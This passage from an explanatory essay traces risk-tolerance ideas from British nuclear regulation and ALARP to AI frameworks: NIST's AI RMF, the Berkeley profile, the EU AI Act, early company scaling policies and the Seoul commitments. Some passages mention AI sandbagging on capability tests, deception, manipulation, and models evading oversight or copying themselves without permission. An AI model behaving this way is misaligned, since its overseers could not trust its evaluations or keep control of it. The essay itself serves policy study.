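# Intolerable-risk thresholds and residual risk reduction for general-purpose AI

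## Tolerable risk and residual risk before general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The most capable ones, called frontier models, could help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and their developers have to decide how much of that danger is too much. An intolerable-risk threshold is the point past which a severe risk is too great to accept without adequate mitigation. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Much of AI risk management consists of comparing a model's residual risk with such a threshold, and repeating the comparison when the model or the world around it changes.

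The ideas of tolerable risk and residual risk are decades older than general-purpose AI models. British regulators developed them publicly in the 1980s for nuclear power stations. Aviation, chemical plants and medical devices have their own versions.

Harm means death, injury, or damage to property, the environment or society. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so "one in a million" describes a risk only if it is stated with what would happen, to whom, and over what period. A nuclear reactor's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any mitigation, is that the core overheats and releases radioactive material. Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling make a release less likely, and an evacuation plan reduces the number of people it would hurt. These measures are called mitigations, or safeguards, and the risk that remains with them in place is the residual risk.

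Whether the residual risk is low enough depends on risk acceptance criteria, the rules that an operator or regulator sets in advance. These rules need not be numerical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several other kinds, including use of the best available technology and the consent of the people affected.

### The three zones

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Until then people had tended to let experts judge the size of industrial risks, and some of those experts thought that public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which it wrote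 for the general reader. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should make the final decision about whether it is tolerable.

The choice of "tolerable" was deliberate. HSE uses "tolerating" a risk to mean living with it to gain some benefit, while monitoring it and reducing it further where possible, whereas an acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it is.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to every industry and drew it as a triangle with three zones. In the unacceptable zone at the top, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can change it enough to bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Few activities fall in this zone. One was the use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns straight from solid to vapour. Britain banned it in 1967 because nobody could find a reliable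 way to control exposure.

The lowest zone is the broadly acceptable one, where risks are about as small as those people ignore in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions there, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies. The tolerable zone lies between the lowest and highest zones. An operator may run a risk in this zone only after assessing it on the best available evidence and reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must also review the risk periodically, since new knowledge or techniques may have made a further reduction practicable.

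HSE built the scheme by combining older kinds of rule, each of which was flawed when used alone. A fixed cap on anyone's risk protects people equally, but it pushes regulators towards unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no limit on the risk to any one person. A rule that everyone must use the best technology would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. The combined scheme applies the cap at the top of the triangle and weighs costs against benefits in most of the rest, with good technical practice as a minimum throughout.

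### Where the numbers came from

HSE based its limits on the risks people already ran. In the early 1990s, a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE made that figure the upper limit for workers. For members of the public, on whom someone else imposes the risk, it set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large industrial plant, which was also the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident. It set the boundary of the broadly acceptable zone at 1 in 1,000,000 a year, roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home.

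After a later inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, HSE left its general limit unchanged but added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public near new nuclear stations. HSE chose this figure because a new station could broadly achieve it, so it reflects what engineering can deliver as much as what people will tolerate.

The method's weakness is that it takes existing risks as the standard without showing that it was right to run them. HSE left the weighing of nuclear power's benefits against its risks to Parliament and the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's present nuclear regulator, nevertheless restates the worker, public and broadly acceptable limits unchanged in its 2026 consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

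In practice, the upper limits seldom affect decisions. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both less than a tenth of the limit for workers. According to HSE, established good practice controls most risks well enough, and public concern often determines the decision before an individual limit becomes relevant. Under the ONR draft, an old installation that exceeds a limit may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement exists in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk. The operator cannot rely solely on the argument that the risk will be above the usual level for only a short time, and inspectors should be wary of an operator who keeps extending that period.

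### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk can allow too high a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a nuclear site's only possible accident would kill all 5,000 people in the nearest town, with a probability of 1 in 20,000 a year. Each resident's yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000, half the public limit of 1 in 10,000, yet few people would call the site safe enough.

Regulators therefore set separate limits on what HSE calls societal risk. HSE tells its inspectors that people mind a single accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A very large accident also ruins land, disrupts politics and destroys trust in whoever was supposed to prevent it. In its nuclear document, HSE considered putting a price on all these harms and multiplying it by the probability of the accident to get a single figure for "detriment". It concluded that nobody could yet do this calculation,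 and compared reactor accidents with other disasters against which Britain already took precautions.

Safety improvements at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year, and ministers deemed the remaining risk just tolerable. By 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had turned that judgement into a general criterion. It proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warned against applying the figure to very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

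The limit is stricter for nuclear sites. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who would die of cancer years later, ONR sets the upper level at 1 in 100,000 a year and the level below which inspectors stop pressing for improvement at 1 in 10 million a year. The imaginary site above comfortably passed the individual test, but its risk of such an accident would be five times the upper level.

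Societal risk also adds up across installations. HSE calculated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as Canvey Island did, even though a single reactor could look much safer.

### Units, and limits on something other than deaths

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance, which Koessler and colleagues cite, failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For an airliner that flies an assumed 3,000 hours a year, that comes to 3 in a million a year. The aviation figure is a thousand times smaller than the British scheme's 1 in 1,000,000 mostly because it is given per flight-hour rather than per year.

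The aviation figure also limits failures of the aircraft, so applying it doesn't require counting deaths. American reactor rules work similarly. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that US operators must show a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1,000,000. British limits on hazardous substances at work are further removed from the harm. They cap the concentration of a substance in the air, because for most substances nobody can calculate the probability of disease from a given exposure. An AI capability threshold, which limits what a model can do, is a similar kind of proxy.

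| What the limit applies to | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 per year | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 per year | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public near a new UK nuclear station, benchmark | 1 in 100,000 per year | HSE |
| Death of any individual, edge of the broadly acceptable zone | 1 in 1,000,000 per year | HSE |
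| Accident killing 50 or more at a major industrial site, upper limit | 1 in 5,000 per year | HSE |
| Accidents killing 100 or more at a UK nuclear site, upper level | 1 in 100,000 per year | ONR |
| Core damage in a US reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing, US | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |

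### Gross disproportion

The meaning of "reasonably practicable", which determines what is required in the tolerable zone, comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards. His widow sued the Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, the Barbados Labour Department's teaching note on the case. The Court of Appeal had to decide what the Board owed its miners.

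Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

The test therefore favours safety, because an operator must adopt a measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A sacrifice only somewhat greater than the benefit does not justify refusing the measure. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives a deliberately extreme example of what an employer may refuse to do, which is to spend £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees. HSE tells its inspectors that whether the particular company can afford the measure is irrelevant.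 Where several measures pass the test, the operator must choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the lowest residual risk, even if a less protective option is cheaper.

HSE has never published a formula for "gross" disproportion. Its nuclear inspectors start from a submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, which HSE summarises as rules of thumb. Costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. This multiplier is called the disproportion factor, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says a factor above 10 is unlikely.

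In an invented example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. A new measure would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 30 years.

- Expected lives saved: ½ × 1/10,000 × 100 × 30 = 0.15
- Value at £2 million a life: 0.15 × £2,000,000 = £300,000
- Ceiling with a disproportion factor of 10: £300,000 × 10 = £3,000,000

If the measure costs less than £3 million, the operator should install it. The yearly chance of the accident then falls to 1 in 20,000, and the operator has to apply the same test to the next measure on the list. In HSE's scheme, no cost-benefit analysis can justify an intolerable risk, so the calculation counts only because the plant is a chemical one. Its starting risk is within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents with 50 or more deaths, whereas a nuclear site with the same odds would be ten times over ONR's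 upper level.

The £3 million ceiling is a rough estimate. Discounting future benefits at 1.5% a year, the highest rate in HSE's checklist, lowers it to about £2.4 million. The ceiling would be £9 million if the accident were three times as likely as estimated, and £1 million if it were a third as likely. HSE warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so an operator could not convincingly justify rejecting a £5 million measure on the basis of this calculation.

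In HSE's own worked example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340 more, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 in HSE's 2003 prices, or about £93,000 after multiplying by ten. These sums are very small for a disaster on that scale because the probability is low, so whoever supplies the probability largely controls the result. HSE guards against this by refusing to accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP case, or as an argument against established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

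The legal basis for ALARP is weaker than its wide use might suggest. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, objects that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim decided a quarter of a century before the 1974 Act under which HSE prosecutes employers. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance and that no authoritative ruling supports its view that the multiplier should rise with the risk.

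There is also a dispute over whether nuclear regulators apply the test too strictly. A taskforce under the economist John Fingleton recommended in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, rather than individual regulators, define what level of risk is tolerable. UK ministers replied in March 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), that the nuclear sector's reading of the tolerability scheme had drifted towards excessive caution with no real gain in safety. Their example was a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. They promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and appointed an expert panel to examine how the sector uses the three zones. They left the scheme itself out of the review, and HSE has also said that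 it does not intend to change its principles. The dispute is about how much risk reduction to require within the tolerable zone, where nearly all the money is spent.

### The assessment loop

Zones and multipliers are useful only after the hazards have been identified. International standards set out a procedure for this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is the general guide to dealing with safety in standards, and ISO 14971 applies risk management to medical devices. Under both, a manufacturer states what the product is for, identifies the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and evaluates the result against criteria set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it, then estimates and evaluates what remains, repeating these steps until the residual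 risk is acceptable.

ISO 31000, a standard for all kinds of organisations, has much the same stages but defines risk differently. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, and the organisation may deal with a risk by transferring or accepting it. A company that insures itself against lawsuits has treated its risk under this definition, but the people it might injure are no safer. Guide 51 concerns harm to people, so only a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe counts as reducing the risk. The difference matters whenever an AI company says it follows "risk management" without saying whose risk it means.

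The loop does not require numerical risk estimates. In 1993 HSE studied Pinner Fair, a street fair on the edge of London that draws about 50,000 people into a few narrow streets. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides, compared what they saw with codes of practice, and listened to residents and police. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". One hazard they found was that workers dismantled rides while crowds were still in the street. Simple changes to the fair's layout and organisation removed some hazards and greatly reduced others. HSE checked again in 1994 and found that conditions had clearly improved.

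When several mitigations are available, safety law ranks them. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by combating it at source, and measures that protect everyone come before measures that protect one person at a time. For hazardous substances, this means avoiding the substance or replacing it with a safer one, then enclosing it or ventilating the workplace, and handing out masks and gloves last. The order matters because workers' safety should not depend mainly on their being careful. For example, glazes made with raw lead compounds used to poison pottery workers, until manufacturers learned to fuse the lead into a glass that the body absorbs far less readily.

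When operators cannot remove a hazard, they use several barriers, so that if one fails, the next can still stop the hazard. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. It fails when one cause defeats several barriers at once. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread their instruments and suspended the emergency cooling of the core. At Chernobyl in 1986, the staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment.

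A mitigation can also create a risk of its own, and the assessor has to check for this before finishing the assessment. Banning one solvent, for example, may drive firms to a more dangerous one. HSE distinguishes between measures that move a hazard and measures that create a different one. If extractor fans carry fumes away from workers and out over the neighbours, the harm to the neighbours counts against the benefit of the fans. If builders put up a screen to shield passers-by from falling tools, the people erecting it may themselves fall, and this new hazard needs its own precautions. If the new risk is still larger than the old one when both are properly controlled, the measure should not go ahead.

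The whole assessment then has to be repeated, as often happens at nuclear plants. An operator who wants to make a significant modification must have it assessed in the same way as the original design. Each reactor also shuts down periodically for inspection and, in the regime HSE described, could not restart without the inspectorate's consent. In addition, periodic safety reviews compare ageing plants with modern standards. A reactor that has not changed can fail this comparison because more has become reasonably practicable since it was built.

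### What made the limits workable

The regulators who wrote these limits could usually take three things for granted: the product had a defined use, there was a record of how such products fail, and a regulator outside the company oversaw it. General-purpose AI has no defined use and no such record, and it is only partly overseen by outside regulators.

A power reactor has a single purpose and a fixed site, so analysts can work out which way the wind would carry a release and calculate the dose to a person living at a given distance from the fence. They cannot list the uses of a general-purpose model, because what it can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which products contain it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Misuse is also a harder problem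 than breakdown, because people can choose the moment that would do the most damage, and a person who wants a weapon will keep trying until some request gets through.

Nuclear analysts have databases of component failure rates, which they combine into a risk figure for the whole plant. Even so, they left a wide safety margin between the calculated risk and the limit to allow for error. In 1988 HSE estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but said the real figure might be as much as ten times higher because its calculations took little account of human error and other factors that were hard to quantify.

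The analysts found software harder to assess than valves. A program can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and experiments showed that programmers working independently on the same problem sometimes make the same mistake. In 1992 HSE would not accept a claim that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and it insisted on a simpler hardwired system as a backup. Designers had kept those programs as simple as they could and written them to a specification, but a general-purpose model accepts any text, and no complete specification of its correct behaviour exists. Koessler and colleagues judge present risk estimates to be highly unreliable for the severe harms that thresholds address.

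The nuclear operator calculated its own risk, but government made the rules and the operator could not approve the result itself. It needed a licence before it could start building, and the inspectorate could then withhold consent at each important stage or order the operator to act. Behrens and Özcan found the same division of labour in food, medicines and aviation, where public agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. In AI they found mainly self-governance, with government oversight that rested mostly on voluntary commitments. Under those commitments, the company that wants to release a model sets the limit and decides whether its model is under it. The EU's AI Act has since placed binding duties on the developers of the most capable models.

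## The first AI risk frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2024

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The framework is voluntary and meant for any AI system in any industry, and its examples include hiring and fair housing. It matters for general-purpose models because later guidance adopted its structure, and because in it a government agency advised developers to stop in some cases.

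### NIST's framework

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies throughout the other three. Under Map, a developer identifies a system's purpose, its users and the people it could hurt. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks, including those that nobody can yet measure. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them. For example, a firm that builds software to screen job applicants would name an executive responsible for it, list the groups of applicants it might treat unfairly, compare its error rates across those groups, and then fix, restrict or drop the software. The firm should repeat the process as the system and its surroundings change, but it may choose among the detailed steps and take them in almost any order.

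A developer following the framework decides at least twice whether to go ahead. The first decision comes at the end of Map, when the developer knows enough about the likely effects to judge whether to build the system. The second comes at a step called Manage 1.1 and draws on the results of testing.

In the framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious negative effects are about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" then, until the developer can manage the risk well enough. NIST does not define "catastrophic" or say who should decide that a risk is unacceptable. In July 2024 it added a companion document for generative AI, which covers twelve areas of risk and more than two hundred suggested actions, according to *Bridging AI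 Risk Frameworks* (2026). In that document, the third example became large-scale risks that "could occur". This wording is easier to understand, since a risk is by definition something that may not happen, but it is so broad that, read literally, it would stop work on nearly any frontier model.

Short of these cases, NIST does not specify how much risk is too much. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives, and says the right level depends on the application. It says organisations should follow any limits their sector or regulator has set and, where none exist, "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore both follow the framework even if one released its model and the other shelved it.

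That is defensible for a framework that has to serve both banks and hospitals, which already have regulators. It works less well for frontier models. HSE thought that the people who bear a risk should ultimately decide whether it is tolerable, whereas NIST's definition starts from the objectives of the organisation that creates the risk. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions about tolerance remain unresolved. Those questions were still unresolved in 2023 for the risk that a chatbot might help someone make a weapon.

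Two of the framework's steps address residual risk. Under Measure 2.6, a developer should demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the tolerance, and that it can fail safely when made to operate beyond its knowledge limits. HSE's inspectors also compare residual risk with a limit, but here the developer supplies both the estimate and the limit. Under Manage 1.4, the developer should document the residual risks to the businesses that acquire the system and to its end users. That step does not mention people who never use the system, such as the victims of a weapon that someone else built with it, although NIST mentions "affected individuals and communities" in its opening chapter.

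The two passages also define residual risk differently. The opening chapter defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, while Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If safeguards block 90% of attempts to misuse a model, the successful attempts are residual risk under the first definition, but a developer could leave them out under the second by listing misuse as a mitigated risk. "Treatment" is also a loose term. NIST includes transferring a risk among the possible responses to it, so buying insurance counts as treatment, as it does under ISO 31000.

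NIST offered no evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer, and left measuring its effects to future work. Its legal standing has been modest. Colorado's original AI law gave companies that followed the framework a possible defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* recounts. The presidential order that promoted the framework was revoked in January 2025, but the framework stayed in place. NIST is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not affect the passages on stopping or on tolerance.

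### The Berkeley profile

Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk management standards for AI address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. A group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, tried early on to adapt NIST's framework to models that do many kinds. It published its guidance in 2023 and revised it as version 1.1 in January 2025. The revised guidance, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), explains what each of NIST's steps should mean for the developer of a large general-purpose model.

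Barrett and colleagues' most important addition is to Map 1.5, where NIST asks organisations only to determine and document their risk tolerance. They tell developers to set unacceptable-risk thresholds that cover any inadequately mitigated risk with a "substantial probability" of a significant, severe or catastrophic outcome. A threshold may be a number, a description or both. It should reflect widely shared views of what is unacceptable for users and society, as well as the company's own appetite for risk. Because frontier models may have unexpected abilities, their developers should consider leaving a safety margin between the worst plausible failure and the threshold.

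They give an example involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company should not develop or deploy an agent that is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, if there is also a substantial chance that it will not follow human intentions in a way that nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect. Under this rule, a company could still deploy a very capable agent that it had good means of controlling, or an unreliable agent that was too weak to hurt anyone.

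The go/no-go decision gets similar treatment. Barrett and colleagues want developers to work through a list of high-priority steps before each major stage of development or deployment, and before each major investment in one. A company would therefore face the question before paying for a large training run, when stopping is still cheap, and again before release. The steps include:

- checking the model against the unacceptable-risk thresholds
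- identifying foreseeable misuse, such as help with cyber, chemical or biological weapons
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses
- tracking important risks even if nobody can measure them yet
- applying controls such as independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release.

The profile is much more specific than NIST's framework about when to assess whether a risk is intolerable, but only a little more specific about where the threshold lies. It does not quantify "substantial". Its scope is also inconsistent. The guidance on thresholds covers significant, severe and catastrophic outcomes, while the summary of the same rule under the go/no-go decision mentions only catastrophic ones. A developer could follow the profile and still set the threshold more or less where it liked, although it would have to record the options it considered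 and its reasons for choosing among them. Members of the Berkeley team later proposed specific thresholds to fill this gap.

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that voluntary guidance was unlikely to be enough. It called for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty on developers to meet those standards, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce that duty.

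Version 1.1 kept this structure. Barrett and colleagues changed the wording to focus more on models and less on the products built on them, and added actions from NIST's generative AI companion. They expanded the material on deception and manipulation, on models that can tell when they are being tested, and on sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test of dangerous capabilities. Sandbagging could lead a developer to believe wrongly that a model is under a threshold. They also added material on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. A separate document now maps the guidance to the final EU AI Act and to the Seoul commitments. Version 1.1 listed agents as a subject for future versions, and in February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate profile for them, as PPC Land reported in *UC Berkeley unveils framework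 as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

### Two standards in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, turned parts of this approach into law. It has one set of risk management duties for high-risk systems and another for the most advanced general-purpose models, and only the first mentions an acceptable level of residual risk.

Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The provider must run a continuous, iterative risk management process over the system's whole life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of what it learns once the system is on the market. It must then reduce the residual risk to a level judged acceptable,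 both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. To do this, the provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for the risks that remain, and finally gives information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

All this closely resembles the product-safety standards for medical devices. Like them, it depends on a known purpose, because the provider tests the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to its intended use. The Act doesn't state how much residual risk is acceptable, so the provider initially judges that too.

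Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold determines which companies have duties but does not limit how much risk they may run. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack.

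Article 55 has no equivalent to Article 9's requirement that residual risk be acceptable. It requires providers to mitigate risks but does not say when they have done enough or when they should withhold a model. A model that might help to cause a mass-casualty attack therefore faces a vaguer test than software that sorts CVs. One likely reason for the omission is that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test against. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, lawmakers left the details to a code of practice, whose safety chapter specifies one way of complying.

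### The first company policies

Before the AI Act came into force, three developers wrote their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is modelled on biosafety levels, the grades of containment that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) sets out the safeguards needed for models with a given degree of dangerous capability. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. They showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for making biological weapons, but were too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine.

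Anthropic would classify a model as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed a limited ability to act autonomously. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were adequate. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before its models reached ASL-3.

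OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in beta in December 2023, separated inherent from residual risk more explicitly. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It did this once before mitigation and again after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if all its scores after mitigation were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

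OpenAI could release a model that scored high for cybersecurity risk, for example, if training it to refuse requests for attack code lowered the score to medium. If the score stayed high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. If the score was critical even with safeguards, OpenAI had to stop development. The score without safeguards still mattered for security, because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

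Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The framework defined critical capability levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These levels are the minimum abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigation. The framework described graded security and deployment measures but did not specify in advance which of them each level would require. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and planned to implement it by early 2025.

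All three companies planned to retest their models as effective compute grew. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI planned new tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, because a model can gain abilities from fine-tuning and better tools without a large new training run. When the companies set these intervals, they had no record of how quickly dangerous abilities appear, because none existed.

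The UK government gave the practice a generic name, "responsible capability scaling". Its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offered the practice to leading developers as one of several options, and noted that it was not designed for less capable systems.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, compared the early policies of three companies in August 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every policy relied on capability thresholds and committed the company to testing whether its models were approaching them. All three covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and some added persuasion and, to a lesser extent, deception. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object that this list covers sudden catastrophes but leaves out slower harms,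 such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms, for which the companies had set themselves no limit at the time. The criticism is fair, but developers can test before release whether a model helps with a pathogen, and nobody has a comparable test for democratic decay.

All three companies have since replaced these first versions.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA,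 an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the commitments' eight clauses as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Clause I commits companies to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Companies will take into account what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the mitigations work. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate.

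Clause II defines an intolerable-risk threshold as the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies commit to setting such thresholds, checking whether a model has crossed them and monitoring how close it is to doing so. They should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, explain how they chose each threshold, and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable.

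A note to the text says that a threshold may be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment context and other relevant factors. The only firm condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached the threshold. A company would not meet this condition if it promised only to avoid "unreasonable danger", or if it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year without a way to estimate the probability.

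**Clause III** requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risk within the thresholds, including changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

**Clause IV** commits companies to set out what they will do if a model's risk meets or exceeds a threshold. They will continue developing or deploying the model only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

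Clauses II and IV are hard to apply together. Suppose a company sets its clause II threshold at the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a new model has this ability. The company adds filters that catch most dangerous requests. The filters reduce the risk, but the model is as capable as before, so it is still over the threshold. To apply clause IV, the company needs a second standard for how good the filters have to be, and the commitments do not supply one. OpenAI's scores after mitigation were an attempt at such a standard.

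**Clause V** commits companies to keep investing in better ways to assess risks, define thresholds and check that their mitigations work. Under **clause VI**, they will assign responsibilities and provide enough resources to carry out the first five clauses. **Clause VII** commits them to publish how they implement the preceding clauses, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under **clause VIII**, they will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their risks and their compliance.

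The promise not to develop or deploy got most of the attention. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, put it near the top, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head of research, welcomed the agreement on "red lines". The promise is the strongest sentence in the text, but other parts weaken it. The company sets the threshold, estimates the residual risk and decides whether it has reached the extreme case in which the promise applies. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models have fallen behind could argue that they do not apply to it. They include no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, approved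 of the promise but told the UK government that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

### The ministers' statement

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to a parallel text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The companies had written "intolerable", which implies a decision that a risk is too great to run. The ministers' word, "severe", only describes how bad the risk is, so it did not commit them to saying what anyone should do once a model crossed a threshold.

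They were more specific than the companies about which capabilities might be dangerous. The first was giving non-state actors meaningful help in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

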